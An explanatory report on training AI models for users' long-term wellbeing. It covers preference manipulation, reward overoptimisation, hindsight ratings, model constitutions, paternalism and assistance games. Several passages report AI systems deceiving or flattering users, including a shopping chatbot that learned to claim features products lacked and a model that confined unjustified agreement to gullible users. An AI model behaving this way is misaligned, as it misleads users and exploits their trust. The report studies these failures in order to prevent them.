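| Their view at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | Any manipulation is fine if they end up approving |
| Their view at the start | It seems to give no reason to change them | It can lock in views they would have outgrown |
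| The views they would have had without the AI | It leaves room for natural growth | It gives up on helping them grow further |
| Their view at each moment, with a ban on altering how their views develop | It rules out influence | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
| Only the next moment | The AI can't plan to change them | It can still exploit them now, and is less useful |
| One ideal set of preferences | It aims at what is really good for them | Somebody has to choose the ideal |
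| Only changes that every possible version of them would accept | It avoids taking sides | There may be no such changes |

An AI that judges outcomes by a person's original preferences may still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable. An ideal set of preferences can fail in the same way if pursuing it turns the person into someone who rejects it.

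Ordinary RLHF is closest to counting the view at the end, because raters judge an answer after it has already influenced them.

The length of time that training considers also matters. Advocates of wellbeing object that approval comes too soon, so they want to reward what happens over months. A longer horizon does expose some harms, such as those of clickbait, which Carroll and colleagues note wins clicks today but loses the reader's trust later. But it also gives a system time to influence people slowly and to make up for any reward lost in the process. Carroll and colleagues prove that this can be a problem for an objective that scores each moment by the person's view at that time. In a fairly broad class of simple cases, if a changed person would give higher scores on average than the original one, such an objective will reward changing them once the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon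 fixes the mistake with Nina's reassurance, but it also increases the reward for lowering her expectations.

The mathematics also can't identify which changes are bad. Suppose Bob hates exercise but would love it after a month of nagging. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy case, but many people would be happy for the AI to nag him. Somebody has to judge whether a change is legitimate by looking at what it is and how the AI brought it about. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help their friends acceptably without having solved this problem.

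### Remedies and their limits

The simplest response is to stop early. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", the developer optimises the measure until life seems to be getting worse, then stops and looks for a better measure. The developer needs to know only whether wellbeing is rising or falling, not by how much. In the worked example, that would mean stopping near (4, 4, 4), which captures all of the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

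It is hard to know when to stop optimising. The medical model got worse after step 240, but only the independent score showed this. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so they want a principled limit on it. With wellbeing, the survey results would also arrive too late to stop the training run.

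Developers can also use several measures, so that exploiting the flaws in one isn't enough. *RubricArmor* (2026) surveys remedies that include training several preference models together and randomly dropping some of a rubric's criteria at each step, so that the target keeps changing. Its own method repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Retraining the preference model on the latest answers also helps, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and never removed the problem.

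Using several measures of wellbeing together works best when they fail in different ways. A life satisfaction scale, a mood diary and a relationship rating are all self-reports, so all three may rise if a user learns to expect less. Adding a test of what the user can do without the assistant would help more than another questionnaire.

The developer can also impose a constraint. If competence must never fall below 4, optimising the measure leads to (4, 4, 4), the best possible result. With a floor of 2, it leads to (5, 5, 2), slightly worse than doing nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must leave everything outside the measure unchanged. Somebody at (1, 5, 6) could then move to (3, 3, 6) and gain about 0.23 points, but somebody already at (3, 3, 6) could gain nothing.

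They also showed that, if everything else stayed fixed, the best outcome would come from changing the measure as circumstances change, so that it always includes what matters most and what matters least at that moment. Neth replies that both remedies require keeping track of what the developer left out because nobody could measure it, and this objection is hard to answer.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how far, and how quickly, a system may shift someone's preferences from how they would have developed under some baseline. That would prevent an assistant from transforming Nina's outlook in a fortnight. But the limit would apply equally to talking her into a bad relationship and to helping her see that she deserved a better one. And nobody can observe how her preferences would have developed otherwise, so the developer would have to estimate this from other people.

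Held-out measures, which the developer never trains on, are probably the most practical safeguard. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tested a training method that scored lower than the standard method on the training rubric (0.549 against 0.564) but higher with an independent judge (0.317 against 0.271). A developer who saw only the training score would have chosen the model that the judge scored lower. However, if a company keeps releasing whichever version does best on a held-out measure, that measure gradually becomes another target. If the held-out measure is itself an LLM judge, it may also share the biases of the LLM judge used in training.

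For the same reason, developers should audit the people who left. A trial should count everyone who got the assistant, including those who deleted it in the first week. Outside a trial, the company could survey 50 former users chosen at random and pay them well enough that nearly all of them answer. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the survey would estimate the leavers' true average to within about 0.55 points, which is easily precise enough to show that they rate their lives 2 while remaining users rate theirs 7. It would also distinguish people who left because the assistant was useless from people who left because they felt better, as some of Mindsurf's users may have. The survey can't reveal harm that people have learned not to see. If Nina left the app convinced that her relationship was as good as relationships get, she would tell the auditor that she was fine.

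## How could a wellbeing objective be built into training?

A developer can't wait six months for a survey after every model reply, so a wellbeing objective needs a faster source of reward. Anderson and colleagues offer the fullest proposal, describing several possible reward signals with very different costs. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's romantic interest.

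Suppose a user named Sam has been on two good dates with Priya and asks an AI assistant why she hasn't answered a text since yesterday. "She's probably just busy" is a reasonable reply. Five weeks later, Priya has cancelled three times and Sam has asked the same question most evenings. The same reply now helps him avoid noticing that she may not be interested. A good training signal would score the reply differently in these two situations, but most signals that are easy to collect would not.

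### Writing it down

The easiest design is to write down how the model should treat people and train it on the text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should give "appropriate weight" to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should not flatter people, or encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in their real interest. Reliance is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about them having other support too.

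The constitution has few strict rules, partly because training a model to follow a rule may also change how it behaves in other situations. Askell and colleagues give the example of training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might then generalise and behave as if it cared more about covering itself than about the person.

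OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 has five core values, and wellbeing isn't one of them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the closest are human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases, which would include Sam's sixth week.

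Developers use these documents to make training data, which then shapes the model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to generate example conversations and rankings of responses. To cover people like Sam, a model could write a few hundred conversations with anxious daters and rank possible replies by how well they fit the passages on flattery and reliance. This would take computing time but wouldn't require surveying users.

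It is hard to say how well this works. OpenAI checks whether its models comply, using the test suite described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). But a model could follow the Spec perfectly and still do users no good, if OpenAI is wrong about what helps them. Neither company appears to have published a trial of whether its document makes users better off. Both companies also admit that their models fall short of these documents. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

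In Sam's case, training would most likely fail because the examples are too short. If each example is a single exchange, a warm reply that admits uncertainty will rank first, which is about right for week one. An exchange from week six would look the same unless the example included the previous five weeks. If it did, the ranking would depend on how much weight the model treats as "appropriate", which the constitution deliberately leaves to judgement. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* also warns that people who talk to a model for long enough can enter feedback loops in which it keeps confirming what they think.

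### Marking each reply

The cheapest training signal Anderson and colleagues propose is a set of behavioural markers that psychology links to wellbeing. An LLM judge could check whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty instead of resolving it too early, invites them to consider another person's perspective, and supports them emotionally without endorsing their interpretation of events. The developer needs only a written rubric and one call to the judge per reply.

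With one point per marker, "She's probably just busy, don't overthink it" would score 0. A reply that sympathised, said that a day's silence could mean several things and asked how Sam would see it if a friend were in his place would score 3. The two replies would get the same scores in week six, because the judge sees only one turn. The design therefore scores harmless reassurance too low in week one. It also gives full marks to the thoughtful reply the fortieth time it appears, when a good reply would mention that Sam has been asking for six weeks.

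*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a version of this problem within a single conversation. It notes that existing methods typically keep the same rubric throughout, although a person may need reassurance first, then understanding, and eventually practical guidance. A rubric whose priorities changed over weeks would suit Sam better, but someone would have to work out when to change them.

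The markers also need checking against what happens to people, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the research they cite links flexible perspective-taking to emotional wellbeing. But being good at seeing other people's point of view is different from being asked "How might she see it?", and a model in training could easily learn to end every response with that question. A randomised trial of a model trained on the markers would show whether they help.

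Training on the thinking that comes before advice might discourage stock phrases. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) use a prompt that tells a language model to read a post as an adviser would and write down what stands out and what the person needs. The notes must quote the post and can't bring in outside diagnoses. A model trained on such notes might learn when the perspective-taking question is worth asking, as well as how to phrase it.

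### Asking people once they know the result

Someone who rates advice immediately after receiving it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice has just influenced that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by collecting the rating after the rater has seen the consequences.

Their main example is a shopping chatbot that can see the details of three products when the customer can't. They score the customer's decision as −1 for buying something that lacks a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scores the lowest available price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1. A customer might need an 8K television when none of the three has 8K. If the chatbot lies about the cheapest one and the customer is 90% sure it is telling the truth, the purchase looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 to them at the time,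 while an honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours the lie. Once the television arrives, the purchase is worth −1, which is less than the 0 from an honest answer.

Exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be slow and often unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the results. A language model plays the customer and makes a choice. The simulation then shows the customer whether the product met their needs before they compare two chatbots' service. This outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so raising the customer's expectations no longer raises the score. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because what the chatbot tells the customer can't affect the inaccuracies.

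The researchers generated 10,000 training comparisons for each of three settings: shopping, restaurants and online courses. A 70-billion-parameter model acted as the evaluator, and the chatbots were small models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method requires a few more model calls per comparison. When the researchers trained the shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of customers' decisions fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that products didn't have. When they used hindsight ratings instead, both satisfaction and real value rose.

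They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
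| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for companies that rely on thumbs-up ratings. People were about equally pleased with both chatbots at the time, and if anything slightly preferred the one that misled them.

This is a large effect in real people, and it is the best evidence for any of these designs. However, the participants weren't spending their own money, and whether a television has 8K is a question with a clear answer. The honesty carried over to subjects other than shopping, but unevenly. On a question-answering test of hallucination, where higher is better, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.41 before this training, 0.52 after hindsight training and 0.38 after training on immediate ratings. On a test of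 sycophancy, where lower is better, the differences were much smaller. The scores, in the same order, were 0.685, 0.667 and 0.700.

For Sam, the simulation would have to generate Priya's behavior. In week one, she might text back the next day in most simulated futures, so comforting him would rightly earn a good hindsight rating. After three cancellations, most futures would probably end badly, with a simulated Sam who wishes someone had warned him. This design can therefore distinguish week one from week six, provided the simulation includes the history.

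However, training would also pass on the simulator's mistakes. Language models may tend to produce stories in which an honest talk brings two people together. If so, the assistant would learn to push users into honest talks. Liang and colleagues argue that using hindsight removes the reward for misleading Sam about what will happen, but the assistant could still get more reward by steering him towards anything that turns out better in the simulation than it would in reality. They accept that simple simulated outcomes may not be enough for long, complicated situations. Carroll and colleagues' objection to counting a person's view at the end also applies to hindsight, since by then the assistant may have changed what the person wants.

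### Predicting how a conversation will end

Simulating weeks of Sam's life for every candidate reply would take a lot of computing. A developer could instead collect conversations with known outcomes, train a model to predict each outcome from the first part of the conversation, and use its predictions to train the AI. The data are expensive to collect because people have to answer a follow-up, but each prediction takes very little computing.

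Recommender systems already do something similar, but with a worse target. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a model that predicts a user's feedback, mainly likes, for each item in a series of recommendations. The system simulates many possible series, adds up the predicted feedback for each, and shows the user the first item from the series with the highest total. A wellbeing version would replace likes with an outcome such as whether the user sees the situation clearly six weeks later.

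Predictions can also fill the long gap between a reply and its result. The method Anderson and colleagues suggest is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Let Φ(s) be the predicted outcome given the conversation so far, s. When a reply takes the conversation from s to s′, the model receives

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward and γ, a number up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reply earns something extra if it improves the forecast, and loses something if it makes the forecast worse.

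Suppose the original reward is Sam's rating, from 0 to 10, of how clearly he sees things after six weeks. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and let the assistant make only one reply. The forecast, Φ, starts at 5 and is 0 at the end, when there is nothing left to forecast.

| Reply | Reward for the reply | Reward at the end | Total with shaping | Total without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting (forecast falls to 4, Sam's rating is 3) | 4 − 5 = −1 | 3 + 0 − 4 = −1 | −2 | 3 |
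| Honest (forecast rises to 6, Sam's rating is 7) | 6 − 5 = 1 | 7 + 0 − 6 = 1 | 2 | 7 |

The honest reply scores 4 points higher either way. Shaping never changes the gap, because training adds each intermediate forecast once and subtracts it once, so the forecasts cancel. (With γ below 1, the discounts match and they still cancel.) Only −Φ for the starting point remains, and it is the same whatever the assistant does. Shaping therefore doesn't change the best way to behave, even if the forecasts are nonsense. Good forecasts help the model find that behavior sooner, because a reply that goes wrong loses points itself instead of sharing the penalty for a bad result with hundreds of others. In week six, a predictor trained on enough users like Sam would lower its forecast after yet another "she's probably busy", and that reply would lose points.

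This guarantee also means that shaping can't repair a bad objective. If the original reward were a heart emoji, worth 9 points for the comforting reply and 6 for the honest one, shaping would turn those totals into 4 and 1. The comforting reply would still score 3 points higher, however good the forecasts were. Anderson and colleagues say that shaping helps with credit assignment (working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome), but that somebody still has to specify the right outcome first. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that even a model given the right objective can learn a different internal goal that was only correlated with it during training.

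The guarantee fails if the developer stops collecting Sam's real rating, which will be tempting because follow-ups are the expensive part. If the final forecast replaces the rating, the total becomes the last forecast minus the first, and the model learns to raise the forecast whether or not Sam benefits. For example, if people who wrote "thanks, that really helps" tended to do well later, a model could raise its reward by getting users to thank it. When the developer collects the real rating, any credit for an empty thank-you is later subtracted from the total.

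*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a working system in 2026, has this weakness. It trained models to give emotional support to users played by a language model. An LLM judge tracks how far the user is from having three needs met: feeling understood, feeling cared for and getting some active help. The distance is √(x² + y² + z²), where x, y and z are how far each need is from being met, and each reply earns points equal to the reduction in distance. If the unmet needs are (3, 4, 0), the distance is 5. A reply that fully meets the first need reduces the distance to 4 and earns 1 point. Training also credits each reply with the improvements that follow it, so a good question can be rewarded even if it helps only several turns later.

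The method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 68.9 to 84.2 on the test from which its training environment was adapted. Training with an ordinary score for the whole conversation reached 73.6. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, the same model gained less than two points, from 56.5% to 58.2% and from 74.0 to 75.7. The formula looks like shaping but has no separate outcome to shape, so the rewards add up (ignoring discounting) to the judge's opinion of how the conversation ended. An assistant could therefore earn full marks from Sam's simulated double every evening for six weeks just by leaving him feeling understood at the end of each conversation.

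No system trained on what real users reported weeks later seems to have been published.

### Comparing whole conversations

The most expensive of Anderson and colleagues' signals comes from comparing whole conversations rather than scoring individual replies. The developer follows up with people and prefers conversations that led to lower regret, greater clarity or progress over those that ended in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". A preference model can learn from these comparisons just as it does from raters' choices between two answers.

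If Sam's six weeks ended in regret, every reply he received would lose the comparison, including the harmless one in week one. Over enough comparisons, these errors should average out, because comfort after one day's silence would appear about equally often in good and bad conversations, while comfort after three cancellations would appear mostly in bad ones.

Getting enough comparisons could take a lot of people. How things go for Sam depends mainly on Priya, so better advice might win only 55% of comparisons with worse advice. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 780 pairs, or 1,560 people who answer the follow-up. The result would show only that one way of advising people like Sam is better than another, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

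Learning from delayed consequences is much easier in a simulation, because nobody can return Sam to the Monday of week three to try a different reply. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained agents to run a simulated business. The researchers could restore the business to a particular morning and let four copies of the agent continue from there with the same history and the same chance events, so the differences in the results came from what the agents did.

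Even with that advantage, the agents sometimes had nothing to learn from. At first they beat a reference run only 4.2% of the time. At that rate, all four copies would fail in about 84% of groups, and if the reward only records success or failure, those groups provide no information about what to do differently. Anderson and colleagues' design has less of this problem, because one of two conversations will usually end at least slightly better than the other.

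### Why not one score?

Anderson and colleagues want training to treat helpfulness, support, truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and the user's agency as separate targets rather than combine them into a single wellbeing score. They would also set explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouraging escalation. The balance between the targets would depend on the situation and the role the user has chosen for the assistant.

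If the reward is a single sum of scores, a reply can make up for dishonesty with enough warmth. Suppose "She's obviously into you" scores 9 for support and 2 for truthfulness, while a kind but honest reply scores 5 for each. The first reply gets the higher total, 11 to 10. Giving truthfulness more weight would fix this case, but a sufficiently comforting lie would still score higher in some other case. The developer can instead maximise w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, where each R is the score on one target and each w is its weight, while keeping the rate of unjustified agreement, C, at or below a limit c. A common way to do this is to subtract a penalty λ(C − c) from the reward and keep raising λ until the model stays within the limit, so that no fixed gain in warmth can make up for exceeding it.

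Limits can also protect people who are never surveyed. Anderson and colleagues want constraints on harm to others, and Priya's case shows why. Sam might be delighted with an assistant that helped him plan a surprise visit to her office, and might say so in every follow-up, but Priya's view would not be recorded.

A limit on the average rate of unjustified agreement doesn't control which users receive it. A model allowed to agree unjustifiably in 2% of conversations can do so entirely with the most gullible 2% of users, which is close to what the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to do. Anderson and colleagues would compare how often different groups get agreement and pushback. That would catch a model that flatters teenagers more than adults, but it would probably miss one that flatters lonely people, because companies don't usually record who is lonely. The limit also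 depends on detecting unjustified agreement accurately, and the detector will most likely be another LLM judge.

### Would better instructions do?

A simpler option is to leave training alone and change the product. A company could instruct its existing model to act as a coach, or add features that discourage endless reassurance. Anderson and colleagues accept that this is faster to improve and easier to govern than a new training objective. But they argue that a model trained for approval will still tend to seek it despite its instructions, and that the company's later optimisation may gradually weaken the good features.

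They don't offer an experiment that shows this, and some evidence points the other way. Instructions can change behaviour a great deal. In the simulated business, a newer model beat the reference run 8.3% of the time, and adding some formulas and practical advice to its instructions raised that to 37.5% without retraining. In the HumaneBench tests, one simple prompt made most models harmful.

That second result also supports Anderson and colleagues, because if a sentence or two of instructions can make a model behave well, a companion app's developer can undo that just as easily. Instructions may also lose their effect over a long conversation. Some models in ImpactBench began by replying as a coach would, then stopped a few turns later when the user insisted. ImpactBench wasn't testing coaching instructions, so this is only suggestive. Researchers could compare the two approaches directly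 and fairly cheaply by giving one copy of a model coaching instructions, retraining another, and putting both through several hundred simulated versions of Sam's sixth week.

For part of Sam's problem, the product matters more than the training. Even a perfectly trained model will respond every evening as if it were Sam's first week if it can't see earlier conversations. Anderson and colleagues want product changes alongside the new objective, including monitoring for repeated reassurance-seeking, lost sleep and reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. The assistant would respond gradually, first slowing down and pointing out the pattern, then asking whether Sam wants a different kind of help, and only later suggesting outside support.

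Spotting the pattern hardly needs AI, since a counter could show that Sam has asked about Priya on 31 of the last 42 evenings. But then the assistant has to tell him, and he won't like it. A model that learned in training to avoid that reaction may mention the 31 evenings and still conclude that Priya is probably just busy.

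## Should an AI pursue people's wellbeing, or help them pursue their own ends?

Sam asked why Priya hadn't texted. He never asked for an assistant that counts his evenings. An assistant trained to improve his life may tell him something other than what he asked. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for their own good.

Friends do it too, and Sam may thank them later. But a friend knows him, has to listen to his reply, and misjudges one person at a time. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, and a few companies make most of the models. A million friends with odd ideas about love make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But if one company's model recommends leaving difficult partners slightly too often, it pushes all its users in the same direction, and some couples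 separate who would have been happy together.

A wellbeing objective also weakens the usual check on bad advice, which is user complaints. Its advocates argue that immediate reactions are a poor guide to what helps, and the experiment with hindsight ratings suggests they are often right. But a developer who believes this can dismiss any complaint by predicting that the user will be grateful in six months. Sometimes that prediction will be wrong, and by then the developer may have trained the next model the same way.

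Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who refuses a child sweets, a therapist who questions a client's story and a mentor who criticises a protégé's ideas. The therapist and the mentor are the better comparisons, because an adult usually chooses them and can leave. No company has a parent's authority over Sam. But a chatbot trained on approval already influences what he believes about Priya, so keeping the present objective wouldn't free him from influence either.

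### Choosing a coach

Anderson and colleagues reply to the objection by making the wellbeing mode optional. People can choose a concierge, which does what they ask; a collaborator, which thinks the problem through with them; or a coach, which challenges them. When the coach disagrees, it gives a short reason based on the evidence or on something the user has said they want. Sam could overrule it, change his goals or switch to another mode. The company would have to say what it had trained each mode to do.

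Most chatbots now act as a concierge whatever the subject. Anderson and colleagues think this helps explain why users complain that a model is too agreeable and then, when the company changes it, that it is cold. Letting people choose also has a practical benefit. Heavy-handed guidance can provoke what psychologists call reactance, where people resist advice because someone is pushing it on them, so a coach that Sam didn't ask for might not work.

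If he can switch whenever he likes, he may pick the coach on a calm Sunday in January and change back to the concierge at 11 p.m. in week six, just when he had wanted the coach to challenge him. When he picks the coach, the company could ask whether any switch back should wait until the next morning. That would restrict him later, but he would have chosen the rule himself.

People who never choose the coach are harder to help. If a chatbot has convinced someone that conspirators are following them, they have no reason to want a more sceptical chatbot. Anderson and colleagues also admit that an opt-in mode doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen layout still steer people. A company that called one mode "Wellbeing" and the other "Basic" would be influencing its users' choice. Anderson and colleagues want auditors to examine these design decisions too.

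### Positive alignment

Laukkonen and colleagues make a broader proposal, which they call positive alignment. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values. Most of this work has aimed to prevent harm, for example by training models to refuse to help with weapons and to let people correct them. Laukkonen and colleagues call this negative alignment and think it has gone well. The earliest language models refused almost no harmful requests, and current ones refuse more than 97%.

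A model can pass every safety test and still flatter people or waste their time. Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI alignment to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century studying mental illness before many psychologists turned to what makes life go well. A positively aligned system would remain safe and also actively support flourishing. They hope this would prevent problems such as sycophancy without anyone having to list them first, much as positive psychology seems to reduce psychiatric symptoms. It would take experiments on models to show whether this analogy with people holds.

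They also point out that harm prevention contains value judgements of its own. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which many people think is wrong.

On paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, a person authorises a system, as a client authorises a lawyer, to help bring their daily actions into line with their larger goals. In technocratic imposition, somebody else sets the goals. They think users who only want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one. They also want many institutions to shape AI systems, so that communities can adapt a general model to their own values. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's core socialist values, but they would also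 worry if a single American lab fixed the values of everybody's assistant.

Putting more institutions in charge doesn't by itself make any of them less paternalistic. A church, school or family could run an assistant that overrides its members, and a teenager in a strict community might much prefer one run by a distant, indifferent company. Being able to use a different assistant is what protects the teenager. Laukkonen and colleagues also leave open when a system may resist what a user says they want. Consent settles the easy cases, but it helps less when a person consented last month and objects tonight.

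### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A public conflict of roughly this kind arose in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April, but many people loved the model. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, after paying customers protested.

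*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users posting under the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion, a source of emotional support and a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts. About 13% showed that the writer relied on GPT-4o for practical purposes such as work, and about 27% showed an emotional attachment to it. Some posts showed both, and roughly two thirds showed neither. Many users objected to losing the choice of model, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

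In September 2025, OpenAI's Nick Turley said that ChatGPT might switch to a different model in the middle of a chat about "sensitive and emotional topics" (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers could still use the model in their own products.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It didn't say it was protecting people from a model that was bad for them. The 0.1% figure probably understates how much people wanted GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. Switching models in the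 middle of emotional conversations fits the charge of paternalism better. OpenAI overrode people's choice of model because of what they were talking about, presumably because it thought the other models would handle those conversations better.

The protests are poor evidence about whether GPT-4o was good for people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to fight its withdrawal, so their attachment may be a safety problem. But people also protest losing things that are good for them, such as a library. And we can't learn from an angry post how its writer was doing a year later, with or without the model.

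OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger without settling that question. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual changes, clear schedules and a period when both models are available. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it withdrew GPT-4o for the second time. But according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, anyone who switched to GPT-5.1 had to switch again 26 days later, when OpenAI retired that model too.

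### Asking instead of guessing

Some researchers would avoid paternalism by giving the AI no view of the good life. In the assistance games behind Russell's proposal, the person and the machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible goals and updates them based on what the person does.

Suppose Nina comes home upset, and her AI assistant thinks there is a 60% chance she wants comfort and a 40% chance she wants a challenge. Giving her what she wants scores 10 points, giving her the other loses 10, and asking first loses 1 because it's slightly annoying. Guessing that she wants comfort scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. Asking and then doing what she says scores 10 − 1 = 9. With these numbers, asking is better than guessing until the assistant is 95% sure what she wants.

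The assistant can also learn without asking. Suppose people who want a challenge begin with "tell me straight" 50% of the time, and people who want comfort do so 10% of the time. If Nina begins that way, the chance that she wants a challenge rises from 40% to about 77%. Guessing is now worth 5.4 points, better than before but still worse than asking.

This depends on the assistant understanding how Nina talks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the machine learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, because the same action can mean different things from different people. If Nina says "tell me straight" out of habit, the assistant learns nothing from it. She may also answer a direct question wrongly, and if she does so 20% of the time, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 points instead of 9.

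Until recently, researchers had solved these games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player has the plan of a house, and an assistant helps build the house without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

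Standard reinforcement learning did badly because most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, and had the assistant use those predictions to search for good actions. With a simulated player, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's own building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

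Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They liked how it learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove others like them.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same with language models. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would get no reward for fooling the user, because the judge would know the task. This could work well for coding, where the task might be a set of hidden tests. It is harder to see how it would work for Nina. Unlike the Minecraft player, whose finished plan doesn't change as the assistant builds, she is still working out what she wants, and the assistant's questions may influence what she decides.

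### Keeping people's options open

Another approach is to give people more power to act, whatever they want to do with it. Researchers call this empowerment, and they usually measure it by how much a person's actions affect what happens next. If Nina can choose between four actions that each lead to a different outcome, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and if all four lead to the same outcome, she has none.

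*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied this to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long passage that goes wrong halfway through because they made a choice that the programmer wanted to make differently. The researchers trained a model to complete the predictable part and then stop. They used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in code that people had written, and trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. If every token has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant learns to write six tokens, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48.

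In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. The training is cheap because it needs no ratings or tests.

A life adviser could do something similar by explaining how a joint lease works and leaving Nina to decide whether to end it. But predictable things can be important. Even if an apology to her partner is easy to predict word for word, it matters that Nina writes it herself. Sam's request for reassurance is likewise the most predictable part of his evenings.

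*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines power as the ability to reach many possible goals. It measures a person's power by adding up the squares of their chances of reaching each goal and taking the base-2 logarithm. The machine never tries to find out which goal the person has. If Nina can reach two goals for certain, she has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. If she has a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals, she has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, because squaring gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably.

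The analysis suggests that such a system would avoid overwhelming people with choices and sometimes check an order before obeying it. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the best policy is to ask for confirmation once. The system would also have a reason to delay anything irreversible, including a wedding. It would eventually go along with the wedding, because delaying it forever would leave the person unable to achieve that goal.

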